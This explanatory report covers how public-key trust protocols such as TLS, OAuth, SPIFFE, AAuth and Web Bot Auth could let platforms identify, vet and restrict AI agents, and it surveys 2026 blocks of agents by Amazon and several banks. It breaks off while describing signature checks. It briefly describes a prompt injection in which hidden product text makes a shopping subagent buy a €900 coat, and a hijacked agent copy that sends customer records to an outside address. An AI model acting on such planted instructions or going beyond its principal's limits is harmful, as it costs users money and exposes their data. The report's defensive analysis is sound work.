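# How cryptographic trust protocols must change so that platforms can vet and restrict AI agents

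## How public-key trust works, and what a platform must decide about an agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, often for someone else. It may search a shop, send an email, fill in a form or place an order. The platform is the website, API or other service that receives the agent's requests and must decide what to allow. Platforms decide using protocols based on public-key cryptography. Engineers built these protocols to let a browser confirm it had reached the right bank, a person connect one online service to another, and programs inside a company recognise each other.

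An agent has an operator and a principal. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent and usually holds its keys. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. A platform that receives a request from an agent may want to know about both, but the standard protocols often don't provide reliable information about either.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

Public-key cryptography uses a pair of mathematically related large numbers, called keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Nobody can feasibly compute the private key from the public one.

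A signature scheme has three procedures. Gen produces a private key sk and a public key pk. Sign(sk, m) turns a message m into a signature s. Verify(pk, m, s) returns yes or no. The scheme is secure if someone without sk cannot produce a valid signature on any new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages they chose.

A successful check therefore shows that someone with access to sk signed exactly m. It does not show who signed, whether they meant well, or when they signed. The time matters because an eavesdropper can copy a signed message and send it again, which is called a replay attack. Protocols counter this by including a timestamp or a one-time random number in m.

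A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name, such as shop.example, for a limited period. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks claims to names, signs it. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of authorities whose keys their makers accept in advance, called trust anchors. For an ordinary website certificate, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain name, so a fraudulent shop can get a certificate for its own domain as easily as an honest one can.

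In TLS, the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https", the server sends its certificate when a browser connects and signs the opening exchange with the matching private key. The browser checks the name, the dates, the authority's signature and the server's signature. Both sides then derive shared secret keys and encrypt everything that follows.

Normally, only the server is checked this way. The server sees the client's network address and some technical traits of its software, but nothing that verifies who is using it. *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), an essay by Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, describes how sites guess instead. For example, a site that allows each visitor ten requests per second might allow a hundred from an address that several people seem to share. Cloudflare points out that public certificate logs and rules for certificate authorities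 hold servers to account, but that nothing equivalent exists for clients.

In mutual TLS, the server asks the client for a certificate too, and the client signs the opening exchange. Businesses use it where the server's owner has already decided which authorities may vouch for clients, for instance between a bank and its payment processor. A shop that serves the public has no list of approved authorities for its visitors.

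### Tokens, OAuth and workload identity

Most platforms recognise returning clients by tokens. A token is a string that a client receives from the platform, or from a login service the platform trusts, and sends with each request. Tokens and certificates are both credentials, meaning statements that a platform can verify by a signature or some other means.

The usual kind of token is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. Anyone who copies one from a log file, or tricks an agent into revealing it, can use it until it expires. With proof of possession, the issuer writes a fingerprint of the client's public key into the token, and the client must sign its requests with the matching private key or use that key in a mutual TLS connection. A copied token is then useless without the private key, but an attacker who controls the client's machine can still have it sign anything.

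OAuth is the standard way for a user to give an application limited access to an account without handing over a password. The application's developer first registers it with the platform's authorisation server, the service that issues tokens, and receives a client ID. When a user later wants to connect the application, four steps follow:

1. The application sends the user's browser to the authorisation server, along with its client ID and the scopes it wants. A scope is a named permission that the platform has defined, such as "read orders" or "create orders".
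2. The user logs in at the authorisation server, sees which scopes the application wants and agrees.
3. The server sends the browser back to the application with a short-lived code.
4. The application exchanges the code for an access token, which it presents to the platform with each request.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that connects AI models to outside tools and data, already uses OAuth to control access. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the login standards body OpenID Foundation, OAuth works well for agents inside a single trust domain, such as one company with one login system, while the user is present. It may fall short when an agent crosses between organisations, acts long after the user has left, or serves several people with different permissions. The client ID also does not distinguish an agent from any other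 program or identify the model or version in use.

Some agents bypass OAuth and type the user's own password into the login page. The login then looks like the user's, and the platform has no record that an agent was involved. South calls for replacing this impersonation with explicit delegation, in which the agent proves what authority the user has given it and remains distinguishable from the user.

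Programs that run inside a company often have no user to log them in, so they need an identity of their own, called workload identity. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that gives each running program a name, such as spiffe://shop.example/refunds, and a short-lived credential that proves the name. SPIRE, the software that implements SPIFFE, checks the machine and the process before it issues the credential, then renews the credential automatically, so the company doesn't have to store a long-lived password in a configuration file.

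SPIRE can do this because the company controls the machines. A shop cannot see into the data centre of an agent's operator. If the two companies exchanged trust anchors, the shop could verify the names that the operator assigns, but it would still have to rely on the operator's claim about what runs under each name. South adds that a traditional workload identity confirms what a program is, but a platform also needs to know how an agent behaves.

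### Admit, vet, restrict

A valid signature or token is evidence that a platform uses to make a three-part decision. The platform first decides whether to admit the request at all. It then vets the agent or its operator, judging whether it deserves access on grounds such as its record, a contract or its legal accountability. Finally, it restricts what an admitted agent may do by limiting which actions it can take, up to what amount, for which recipient and until what time.

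Checking an identity doesn't settle any of the three. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes Web Bot Auth, a scheme in which bots sign their requests. The signature identifies the bot, and the publisher then separately decides which bots to allow.

The American broker Charles Schwab makes all three decisions separately. Cohen's *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (2026) reports that it blocks agents that try to log in to client accounts on the client's behalf. Schwab does admit AI models through its own MCP server, where it controls authentication. It also chooses which models may connect. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a pilot for traders that began with a single model. Connected models cannot move money, and Cohen notes that Schwab gives Anthropic's Claude for Financial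 Advisors read-only access.

A platform can also publish its restrictions and ask agents to follow them. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes that sites list the interactions they permit in a file called agent-permissions.json. Compliant agents will follow a site's policy if they can read it, and sites could then concentrate on blocking the agents that break the rules. The paper's expectation that many agents would comply is a suspicion, based on an analogy with search crawlers that respect robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. Schwab's ban on moving money, by contrast, doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, because the broker enforces it on its own server.

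### Four kinds of agent

How well a scheme works depends on where the agent runs and who controls the machine. Four cases cover most of the range.

A cloud-hosted personal agent, such as Meta's Muse or OpenAI's Dots, runs on its operator's computers and works for one member of the public. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a dedicated secure computer for each Muse, with its own browser. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that the computer is a virtual machine in Meta's cloud and that the user can watch the browser at work. According to Meta, the same machine holds the user's data and credentials for other services, and Meta plans to let Muse use logins already saved in the password manager 1Password. Such an operator is well placed to sign requests because it is one large company with stable keys, but its signature alone does not let a platform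 tell its many customers apart.

Other agents run in the user's browser or on their device. OpenClaw, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes as an open-source agent that runs locally, has spread quickly since its release in November 2025. Its requests come from the user's connection and can look like ordinary browsing. The user is both operator and principal, holds any keys, and can alter the software. Asking such agents to identify themselves reduces the user's privacy. Cloudflare sees no meaningful difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and a person who books them by hand, and argues that both need anonymity.

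Existing schemes handle a company's internal workloads most easily. If a shop runs an agent that reads its order database and issues refunds, the shop owns the machines, assigns the agent's name through SPIFFE or something similar, and sets its permissions centrally. This becomes harder when the agent calls a service outside the company, as in South's example of a business agent that uses both internal sales records and an external market-research API.

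A short-lived subagent is a helper that any of the other kinds of agent can create for part of a job. It may exist for only a few seconds. Its parent has to give it some authority, and the simplest way is to hand over the parent's own token, which lets the subagent do everything the parent may do. Attenuation is safer. It means narrowing a credential before passing it on, so that the receiver can only do less. South warns that agents which create further agents produce long chains of authorisation without clear mechanisms for attenuation.

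### An example: Ana's coat

Ana tells her cloud-hosted personal agent to buy a winter coat from an online shop, for at most €150, before 18:00. The agent creates two subagents. One searches the shop's catalogue for coats in her size, and the other fills the basket and pays. Ana is the principal, the company that hosts her agent is the operator, and the shop is the platform. The main agent and the two subagents are each an instance, which is a running copy of the software.

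The shop receives requests from the operator's data centre, where other customers' agents also run. The agent can use TLS to confirm that it has reached the right shop. If the operator signs the requests, the shop can confirm that they came from the operator. If Ana has an account with the shop and the operator registered with it in advance, an OAuth token can show that she allowed the operator's application to place orders.

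The €150 and the 18:00 appear nowhere in this evidence. A plain scope such as "create orders" doesn't include a price. A token has an expiry time, but the authorisation server normally sets it without reference to Ana's deadline. If text hidden in a product description causes the checkout subagent to order a coat for €900, the signature and token are still valid and the scope still covers the action, so the shop has no technical ground for refusing.

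Standard schemes rest on five assumptions, each of which this purchase breaks:

- A stable, named party holds the key, whereas the checkout subagent may exist for a minute under a name that the shop has never seen.
- The parties register in advance, whereas Ana can name any shop and her operator cannot have signed up with all of them.
- Developers know which permissions the software needs when they build it, whereas Ana's agent works them out from a sentence that she typed this afternoon.
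- Each client stands for one user, whereas a site sees the shared agent and not the person behind it, as Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports.
- A key is a good enough guide to its holder's behaviour, whereas the same agent with the same key may buy the right coat or, after reading a malicious page, the wrong one.

The assumption about permissions has been safe because conventional programs act on clicks and form entries, which have a fixed meaning. An agent has to interpret ambiguous input such as free text, images or a forwarded email, and South treats this ambiguity as a main reason agents need new authorisation models.

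Dropping the assumption that clients register in advance can also remove a protection. Early versions of MCP relied on automatic registration, which lets any client obtain a client ID from any server on request. Clients no longer had to sign up everywhere beforehand, but South objects that this fills servers with anonymous clients that have no link to an accountable developer or company. Newer proposals for agents, including the AIMS and AAuth drafts, have to replace the accountability that advance registration provided.

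### The blocking of personal agents in October 2026

Meta launched its AI assistant Muse on 8 September 2026, and within two weeks Amazon had blocked it from shopping on its site. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and had first asked Meta to remove the site from Muse (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). TechSpot reported that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI (*Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*, 2026).

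Banks followed in October. On the 13th Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank would not let just any outside agent in. A spokesperson quoted in *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) said the bank stops third-party agents that obtain customers' banking credentials, but supports data sharing that customers authorise through open-banking providers. Citigroup and Bank of America have set similar limits. Outside finance, *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (Neely, 2026) summarises reports that Delta is stopping agents from booking tickets, Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme, and users have met new blocks at Cars.com and Amtrak.

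Schwab has seen few login attempts by agents so far. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, told advisers in late October that the firm might see a particular agent try to log in 30 to 50 times a week, which he took as a sign that few clients want to hand over their credentials. The count can include only agents that Schwab's systems recognise, so it would miss a local agent that passes for the client's own browser.

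Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, attributes these blocks to security concerns, sites mistaking agents for scrapers, and deliberate blocking by particular companies. Better cryptography would help with some of these causes more than others. A signed request could clear up a mistaken identity, but it could only partly address security concerns because an agent with a known operator can still misbehave.

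Deliberate blocking is different, because the platform often knows whose agent it is refusing. Amazon named Muse and contacted Meta about it, and Schwab can count attempts by particular agents. According to *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press (财联社), Wurster is concerned about outside agents that use a client's credentials and operate in Schwab's systems beyond its control, rather than about AI itself. A certificate proving that the agent came from Meta would not address that concern.

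Liability is a second reason to refuse a known agent. 财联社 reports that no US federal law fully settles how an agent's developer, the company that deploys it and its user should share a loss it causes. Dimon holds that customers who authorise an outside agent must answer for that decision. A bank that expects disputes with customers over mistaken transfers may prefer to keep out even agents it can identify.

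Platforms can also have financial reasons to restrict agents. A shop that lets another company's agent choose products may lose its direct relationship with the customer, and Bishop places Amazon's block within an industry fight over that relationship. Yelp's condition for access is payment. Banks may want to protect their deposits, in addition to the security concerns they state in public. Torsten Sløk, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that AI assistants could automatically move deposits from current accounts, which pay about 0.1% on average in the United States, to online accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. The chief executive of Wells Fargo called the worry completely exaggerated, since customers can already switch online quickly.

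Meta's response to the blocks, in Neely's summary, is that a site that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer using it. Meta is also developing a protocol called Poppy with Sierra, which makes AI for customer service. Hong reports that Poppy sets out how a personal agent should identify itself to a company, get the customer's consent and then carry out the task. Poppy would address JPMorgan's complaint about agents that log in as the customer if the bank accepted the protocol, but it would not settle who pays for a mistaken transfer.

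Other financial firms have let in outside agents but set different limits on them. According to Cohen, Robinhood announced in May that investors could connect third-party agents to trade shares and make card purchases without approving each transaction. Hong describes stricter terms at the German bank Scalable Capital, which opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August. Users had to approve every trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

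## What an agent's credential identifies

When a platform blocks an agent or limits its spending, it needs a way to identify what the restriction applies to. A credential might identify any of five things, which in Ana's purchase are: the operator (the company that hosts her agent), the agent software (the product that company runs), the running instance (the subagent at the checkout), the model and its configuration (the AI model with its instructions), or the principal (Ana).

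### Five possible names

*OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) gives an example of a token that identifies most of these separately. The profile is a draft with no official standing yet, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. In the example, Alice has an AI assistant sort the issues in her project tracker. The token has separate fields for Alice, the assistant's client ID, the running session (sess-9f2c) and the model (atlas 7.3).

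The operator is the party a platform can sign a contract with or contact after an incident. A platform that knows only the operator has to treat all of the operator's customers alike. If one customer's agent floods a shop with requests, the shop must either tolerate the requests or block the agents of all the operator's customers.

Knowing which software an agent runs helps when a particular product or version has a known flaw. It doesn't reliably identify who is responsible, since anyone can run an open-source agent such as OpenClaw. A product name alone doesn't prove which software sent a request, because any attacker can copy the name, as *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out.

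A platform that knows an instance's name can slow down or block that one running copy and leave the rest alone. *Client instances are actors not new clients*, a post on McGuinness's blog, describes a hypothetical breach in which a copy of a vendor's planner-agent, acting for Alice, sends 80,000 customer records to an outside address. The token is valid, Alice approved the scope, and the proof of possession matches. The log contains the client ID, Alice's name and a fingerprint of the key, but it doesn't show which of the vendor's thousands of running copies made the call. The customer may have to shut them all off. If the token had named the instance and its parent, the vendor could have stopped that one copy. The name would not have prevented the theft, though, and tokens already issued to the instance could keep working until they expired.

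A platform that knows the model can set a minimum version. In McGuinness's example, the tracker lets an assistant change issues only if its model is version 7 or later. But the field covers only the main model the operator configured, and the agent may send individual steps to other models. Two agents on the same model can also have very different instructions and memories. Verifying that the stated model is the one running is a separate problem.

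The principal's name lets a platform apply the permissions of an existing account. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) describes a campus network that can verify an agent but not whom it works for, and so may admit it only as a guest. The paper proposes a dual-identity credential containing the identifiers and public keys of both the agent and its owner. The network could then give an agent working for Alice in research and development her department's access. Alice's name still doesn't show that she approved a particular action, and using it on every platform would let platforms track her.

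### The client ID: a program or one copy of it

OAuth's client ID can stand for a program or for a single copy of one. Flanagan (2026) writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the field has not always been precise about this distinction. She reports that engineers discussed it at the IETF's 127th meeting in November 2026, in a joint session of the OAuth working group and the group on Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE), which is standardising identities for running programs.

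The ID usually covers the whole program. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertions using Actor Tokens*, gives the example of Slack, whose OAuth client runs on phones, in browsers and on servers. But where software has to register with each server it connects to, one program can collect many IDs. Emelia S. (2024), writing to a web standards mailing list, cites a server in the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media sites. The server had about 40,000 users and 465,000 registered OAuth applications. Most of these were presumably the same few programs registering repeatedly.

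A shop that blocks a client ID may therefore shut out one installation or every customer of a product, and it can't tell which from the ID. The ID also has meaning only at the server that issued it, which is why *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) classes it as a local identifier. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) notes that a client ID from Google has no meaning at GitHub.

One remedy would be to register every copy as a separate client. The blog post estimates that 1,000 agents, each creating five subagents a day, would need about 1.8 million registrations a year. Platforms would also lose sight of the application that the copies belong to. McGuinness instead keeps the client ID for the program and adds a name for the instance:

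1. The operator lists, in its client's registered details, the issuers that may vouch for its instances.
2. When an instance starts, one of these issuers checks it and signs a short-lived statement with the instance's name, the client ID and a fingerprint of the instance's public key.
3. The instance presents the statement to the authorisation server, which checks the signature and confirms that the issuer is on the operator's list.
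4. The server issues an access token that names the user and the instance in separate fields and works only with the instance's key.

Hardt's AAuth, a protocol designed for agents as an alternative to OAuth, gives each instance its own name and key from the start, instead of a shared client ID.

These proposals define an instance differently. For Chan and colleagues, it is roughly one chat session, and regenerating an answer creates a new instance. In the blog post, containers, function calls and installed copies are instances, but user sessions are not. McGuinness's later profile for agents allows one instance per user session. Two platforms that both limit requests "per instance" could therefore treat the same agent quite differently.

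### Four designs for the identifier

The first design is a URL where the operator publishes its keys, such as https://agents.example.com/assistant. McGuinness describes client IDs of this type, which lead to a public document about the client. Any platform can get the keys from this document without registering the client beforehand. The URL normally identifies the operator's software, so all copies share it. It also depends on a domain name, which somebody else can register if the operator lets it lapse.

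A WIMSE identifier is a URI (a string in a standard format similar to a web address) that is unique within one trust domain, usually a single organisation. SPIFFE names such as spiffe://shop.example/refunds are a widely used form. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), the draft that proposes AIMS, gives every agent exactly one such identifier. The identifier stays the same for the lifetime of the workload identity, while short-lived credentials tie it to the current key.

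The operator decides whether the name stands for a service or one instance. The refunds name above could cover a hundred copies, whereas the blog post uses spiffe://vendor.example/ns/planner/instance/search-sub-92ae for a single subagent. An outside shop can verify either name only if it accepts the domain's trust anchor. Brian Campbell, a participant in the WIMSE group's July 2026 meeting, held that WIMSE belongs inside a trust domain and OAuth outside it, according to meeting notes published by the IETF.

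AAuth gives each agent instance a name under a provider's domain, such as aauth:planner.7f3c@vendor.example. The provider, a server, assigns the name and signs a token that ties it to the instance's current key. Hardt recommends that this token last no more than 24 hours. The session name in McGuinness's example works much the same way.

The simplest identifier is a hash of the public key, id = H(pk). H is a function such as SHA-256 that turns any input into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same string. An agent can generate a key pair and compute its identifier without asking anyone. A platform checks the identifier by hashing the key that verifies the agent's signature. The drawback is that an agent can get a new identifier, H(pk′), by generating a new key pk′.

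| Identifier | The key rotates | The agent moves to another host | The operator starts a second copy | A thief copies the private key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL with published keys | Same name; the operator publishes the new key | Same name | Both copies share the name | The thief can pose as the agent until the operator withdraws the key and platforms refresh their stored copy |
| WIMSE or SPIFFE URI | Same name; the agent gets a new credential | Same name if the new host is in the trust domain and passes its checks | Shared or separate names, as the operator chooses | The thief can pose as the agent until the short-lived credential expires |
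| Per-instance name under a provider | Same name; the provider issues a new token | Same name, unless the agent changes provider | The new copy gets its own name | The thief can pose as the agent until the token expires |
| Hash of the public key | New name | New name if the agent gets a new key there | New name if the copy has its own key | The thief can use the name indefinitely, and the owner has to abandon it |

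Key rotation is routine, so the weakness of the hash matters in practice. In McGuinness's example, the operator moves Alice's session to another machine mid-task and gives it a new key. The session keeps its name, so the tracker's log and request limits carry over. If the name had been a hash of the key, an agent that had used up its requests would have had its limit reset. McGuinness therefore forbids issuers from deriving an instance's name from its key. Platforms can still see the key's fingerprint in the token.

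The per-instance design doesn't settle who issues tokens to agents that people run themselves. One passage of Hardt's draft lets a self-hosted agent act as its own provider and sign its own tokens, while another requires every agent to get its token from a separate provider. If self-signing is allowed, the name of a local OpenClaw agent is only as reliable as its user. If a separate provider is required, the user has to sign up with one before the agent can identify itself.

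### Short lives, shared keys, swapped models and discarded names

Ana's checkout subagent may run for less than a minute. A URL covers it with no extra work but doesn't distinguish it from its siblings. The subagent can immediately create a key and use the key's hash as its identifier, but nobody could tell from the hash whose subagent it is. A SPIFFE system or an agent provider can issue names automatically, and AAuth also records the parent. A subagent might be named aauth:planner.7f3c+search1@vendor.example, with the parent's name in a separate signed field. Under AAuth, a subagent cannot create its own subagents, and its parent must get authorisation for it.

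The two drafts differ on whether the platform should see which agent created a subagent. McGuinness puts the subagent and its parent into the access token, so a compromised agent can't shed its identity by creating subagents. Hardt removed a similar chain from AAuth because a platform has no relationship with the parties further up the chain and can't evaluate them. In AAuth, the record stays with the person server, a service that represents the user and approves the agent's requests. A platform that catches a misbehaving subagent would need that server's help to find the parent.

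If a thousand copies hold the same private key, none of the four designs can distinguish them, because Verify(pk, m, s) returns yes for a signature from any of them. The copies could put different names in their messages, but each could also sign under another's name. Reliable separate names therefore require separate keys, and the issuer must also assign the names properly. McGuinness warns that an issuer could give one name to a pool of instances, and that the authorisation server could not detect this.

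An operator can also replace the model behind an agent and keep the key. All four identifiers can stay the same, along with any reputation the agent earned with the old model. Chan and colleagues would split the ID into a system part and an instance part, and change the system part whenever the model changes, including after fine-tuning (further training on new data). McGuinness keeps the instance's name but requires a new signed statement about the model before the instance may obtain more tokens. In his example an access token lasts 30 minutes, so the tracker could keep relying on the old model's name for that long. The delay is longer if the agent may renew its token without new evidence. An operator could also ignore the rule without the authorisation server detecting it.

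An operator with a bad record can drop its name and take another. A new key is free, and a new domain costs little. A new SPIFFE trust domain is also easy to create, but an outside platform would first have to accept its trust anchor, which gives the platform a chance to question the operator. A provider that assigns names can limit how many instances each customer creates, as McGuinness recommends, but this doesn't help if the provider is the bad operator. Under McGuinness's rules, an issuer may not reassign an old name to a different instance, but an old operator can still return under a new name. A clean record under a new name is therefore weak evidence, and a platform may want someone it already trusts to vouch for the operator.

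### The case for identifying individual agents

Chan and colleagues argue that each instance should have an ID, which they define as an identifier together with information about the instance. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI agents will increasingly do things that affect other people, such as make payments and phone calls, and those on the other side must decide whether to deal with them.
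2. To decide well, and to put things right afterwards, they need information such as past incidents, safety certificates and whom to contact to shut the agent down.
3. Some of this information differs between instances of the same system, because users instruct them differently, attackers hijack some, and others malfunction.
4. Existing mechanisms do not single out an instance across platforms. An API token identifies a user or device at one service, an account only separates one user from another, and published documentation describes a whole system.
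5. A verifiable identifier would let people attach the information to the right instance.

The third premise makes this an argument for naming instances as well as operators. In the case of the €900 coat, thousands of identical subagents may have bought the right coat that day while one read a malicious product page. But an instance's record is less useful when the instance is short-lived. A list of incidents helps a platform judge an agent that has run for months, whereas Ana's checkout subagent no longer exists by the time anyone reports it. Chan and colleagues accept that such records will matter more for future agents that persist, and suggest linking each ID to those of the instances that created it. A user could break such a link by pasting an old conversation into a new session.

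To support the fourth premise, they imagine an agent that recommends films and products and begins to spam discussion forums. One forum can revoke its token, but the agent can keep spamming the others. If every forum saw the same ID, their reports could be combined, and the operator could find the agent and shut it down. This benefit requires the same identifier on every platform, which also makes tracking possible. They concede that in another scenario, where an agent directs subagents to make scam calls, police could trace network addresses instead, so IDs might only save time.

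The fifth premise is the hardest to satisfy. TLS prevents an attacker from altering an ID in transit, and a signature exposes an ID forged in another issuer's name. To prevent an attacker from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent, the issuer has to tie the ID to the instance's own messages. Even then, a user could lend an ID to someone else or use it to buy something for that person, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor. Chan and colleagues warn that a misused ID could lead to accusations against an innocent user, and that investigators should not treat an ID as conclusive evidence. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent IDs to the process IDs that let an operating system stop one program without stopping the rest, but adds that attackers could use agent IDs to target particular agents and their users.

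Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with agent IDs, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people. They would still let agents without an ID use services, perhaps with tighter limits on the number of requests. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) also includes weaker identifiers that show only that some agent was involved, which may be enough in other settings.

### Proof of authority without identity

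For many decisions, a platform may not need to know who or what the agent is. Flanagan points out that an agent can show it has authority for an action without revealing who gave it that authority.

Suppose Ana's bank signed a payment authorisation for one coat costing at most €150, valid until 18:00 and tied to the checkout subagent's key. The shop could check the signature, the price and the time. It would refuse the €900 coat without knowing which subagent was asking or which model it used. If the shop had checked only an instance name, it would have accepted that order. McGuinness acknowledges that identifying an instance does not constrain what a hijacked agent does within its existing scope.

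Hardt has a different reason for withholding the agent's name, which is that a platform that can't see which product is calling can't favour one company's agents over another's. AAuth offers platforms five modes for granting access, and in three of them no token that the platform reads names the agent or its provider. The platform learns who the person is instead, so Ana would keep her order history if she switched to another provider. Withholding the name would make some existing policies harder to apply. A broker such as Schwab, which chooses the models that may connect, would have to use one of the modes in which the agent's own token reaches the broker or the server that evaluates its policy.

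Proof of authority works only for actions that need authorisation. Nobody needs permission to browse a shop's catalogue, so the shop needs some other basis for limiting an agent that sends 10,000 searches. Disputes are another difficulty, and Flanagan herself considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent, because someone has to work out who was involved when a purchase goes wrong.

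The shop doesn't need all the names at the time of sale to settle such a dispute later. For Ana's coat, it could keep the payment authorisation, the operator's name and a session number that only the operator can link to her.

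## Proving who sent a request without prior registration

The shop can record the operator's name with Ana's order only if it has good evidence that the name is right. It has never dealt with this operator, so it has no account, contract or shared password to check. Web Bot Auth, a scheme in which bots sign their requests, is designed to supply that evidence on first contact. Older ways of recognising a client either provide too little evidence or require an arrangement beforehand.

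### Names, addresses, shared keys and client certificates

A browser or bot usually sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names its software, but anyone can copy it. Even honest agents have a reason to send a misleading string, because many use Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Chrome, and naming Chrome helps ensure that sites display pages as they would for Chrome. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, logged a visit from OpenAI's agent whose string named Chrome on a Mac, although another header gave the operating system as Linux. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 agents, six of which use Chrome-like strings and connect from home or local addresses, so their traffic resembles a person's.

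A site can check the network address instead. This works for a search crawler with stable addresses. When a visitor to Willison's page identified itself as Microsoft's Bingbot, he entered its address in a Microsoft tool, which confirmed that the address was Bingbot's. Agents often run on rented cloud machines, whose addresses are harder to trace to an operator. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the IETF draft that defines Web Bot Auth, that the cloud company publishes these addresses as its own, the operator publishes them again, and little connects them to that operator. An operator could buy its own addresses, but they are expensive and may have a bad reputation from earlier use. An agent on Ana's laptop would use her home network's address, which reveals nothing about the agent.

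An API key, a secret string known to both the client and the platform, is better evidence, but they have to exchange it first. If each of 50 operators needed a different key for every one of 100,000 sites, they would have to arrange five million keys. An operator could send the same key to every site, but any of those sites could then pose as the operator elsewhere. Meunier and Major also rule out signatures based on a shared secret. Both sides can produce such a signature, so it can't show a third party which of them did.

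Mutual TLS comes closest to solving the problem. Certificate authorities used to mark ordinary website certificates as valid for clients as well as servers. An agent connecting to the shop could therefore have presented its operator's certificate for operator.example. The shop could have checked the certificate against the public authorities that browsers trust and learned the operator's domain name without any earlier contact.

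Public authorities are now withdrawing these certificates because Google wants the authorities that Chrome trusts to vouch only for servers. Since 15 June 2026, Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has required any new intermediate certificate, which an authority uses to sign other certificates, to be for servers only. The same rule will apply to every website certificate issued from 15 March 2027.

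Certificate authorities are ending support for client authentication on different dates. Let's Encrypt's *Ending TLS Client Authentication* (2025) gives 8 July 2026 as the final day for customers who were already using a special option. Google Trust Services' *Client Authentication Certificates (clientAuth) Deprecation* (2025) sets out a withdrawal in two phases, starting in November 2025 and April 2026. DigiCert still marks certificates for client use on request. According to its *Removing the client authentication EKU from public TLS certificates*, it will stop on 1 March 2027, and certificates issued before then will work until they expire.

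Operators can still get client certificates elsewhere, and DigiCert suggests either a private authority or X9, a separate certificate system for dealings between organisations. But the shop must accept such an authority before it can check the certificate, which again requires an arrangement in advance. Mutual TLS is also awkward for any site behind a traffic filter such as Cloudflare's, because the TLS connection ends at the filter and the site doesn't see the client's proof. A signature inside the request can pass through the filter to the site.

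### How Ana's agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth is a set of rules for using HTTP Message Signatures, a more general standard for signing web requests. Developers of a web payments system announced an early version of that standard in 2013, in W3C's *HTTP Signatures draft published at IETF*. In *Signing HTTP Messages*, Backman, Richer and Sporny (2020) describe a method that lets the sender choose which parts of a message to sign, since proxies may change the others. The IETF published the finished standard as RFC 9421 in February 2024.

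According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth on 15 May 2025. An IETF working group adopted it on 1 September 2026. It is still a draft, and the September version expires on 5 March 2027.

Suppose Ana's search subagent asks the shop for its page of coats at 14:00 UTC on 5 December 2026. The signed request would look like this, with the long values left out:

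```
GET /coats HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://operator.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796479200;expires=1796479260;
    keyid="<fingerprint of the key>";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:<signature>:
```

The sender proves its identity with three headers. Signature-Agent gives the URL where the operator publishes its keys. Signature-Input lists what the signature covers and under which conditions. Signature contains the signature itself. A request can carry more than one signature, so the label sig1 shows which header values belong together.

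The items in parentheses are the covered components, meaning the parts of the request that nobody can change without invalidating the signature. Every signature must cover the site's domain, which the standard calls @authority, or the full web address, @target-uri. It must also cover the signer's own entry in Signature-Agent. Four parameters follow:

- created is the time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970.
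- expires is the time after which the site should reject the signature, here one minute later. Meunier and Major recommend at most 24 hours.
- keyid is a SHA-256 hash of the public key. It tells the site which of the operator's keys to use.
- tag must be web-bot-auth, so that a site can ignore signatures made for other purposes.

To sign, the agent writes the covered components and the parameters out as a short text in a fixed format:

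```
"@authority": shop.example
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://operator.example"
"@signature-params": <the value of sig1 in Signature-Input>
```

This text is the message m from the signature scheme described earlier. The agent, or a signing service that its operator runs, computes s = Sign(sk, m) and puts s in the Signature header.

### How the shop checks the request

The shop has never heard of operator.example. It checks the request as follows:

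1. It reads the three headers and confirms that the tag is web-bot-auth.
2. It compares created and expires with its own clock. The signature is good from 14:00 to 14:01.
3. It looks in its store for a key saved under both the operator's URL and this keyid. On first contact it finds none.
4. It fetches the operator's key directory over HTTPS from a fixed path, https://operator.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory. The directory is a file of public keys. The shop picks the one whose hash matches the keyid and saves it for later requests.
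5. It rebuilds m from the request it actually received, putting the components in the order that Signature-Input lists them.
6. It runs Verify(pk, m, s). If the answer is yes, it attributes the request to the directory's URL and applies whatever policy it has for that URL.

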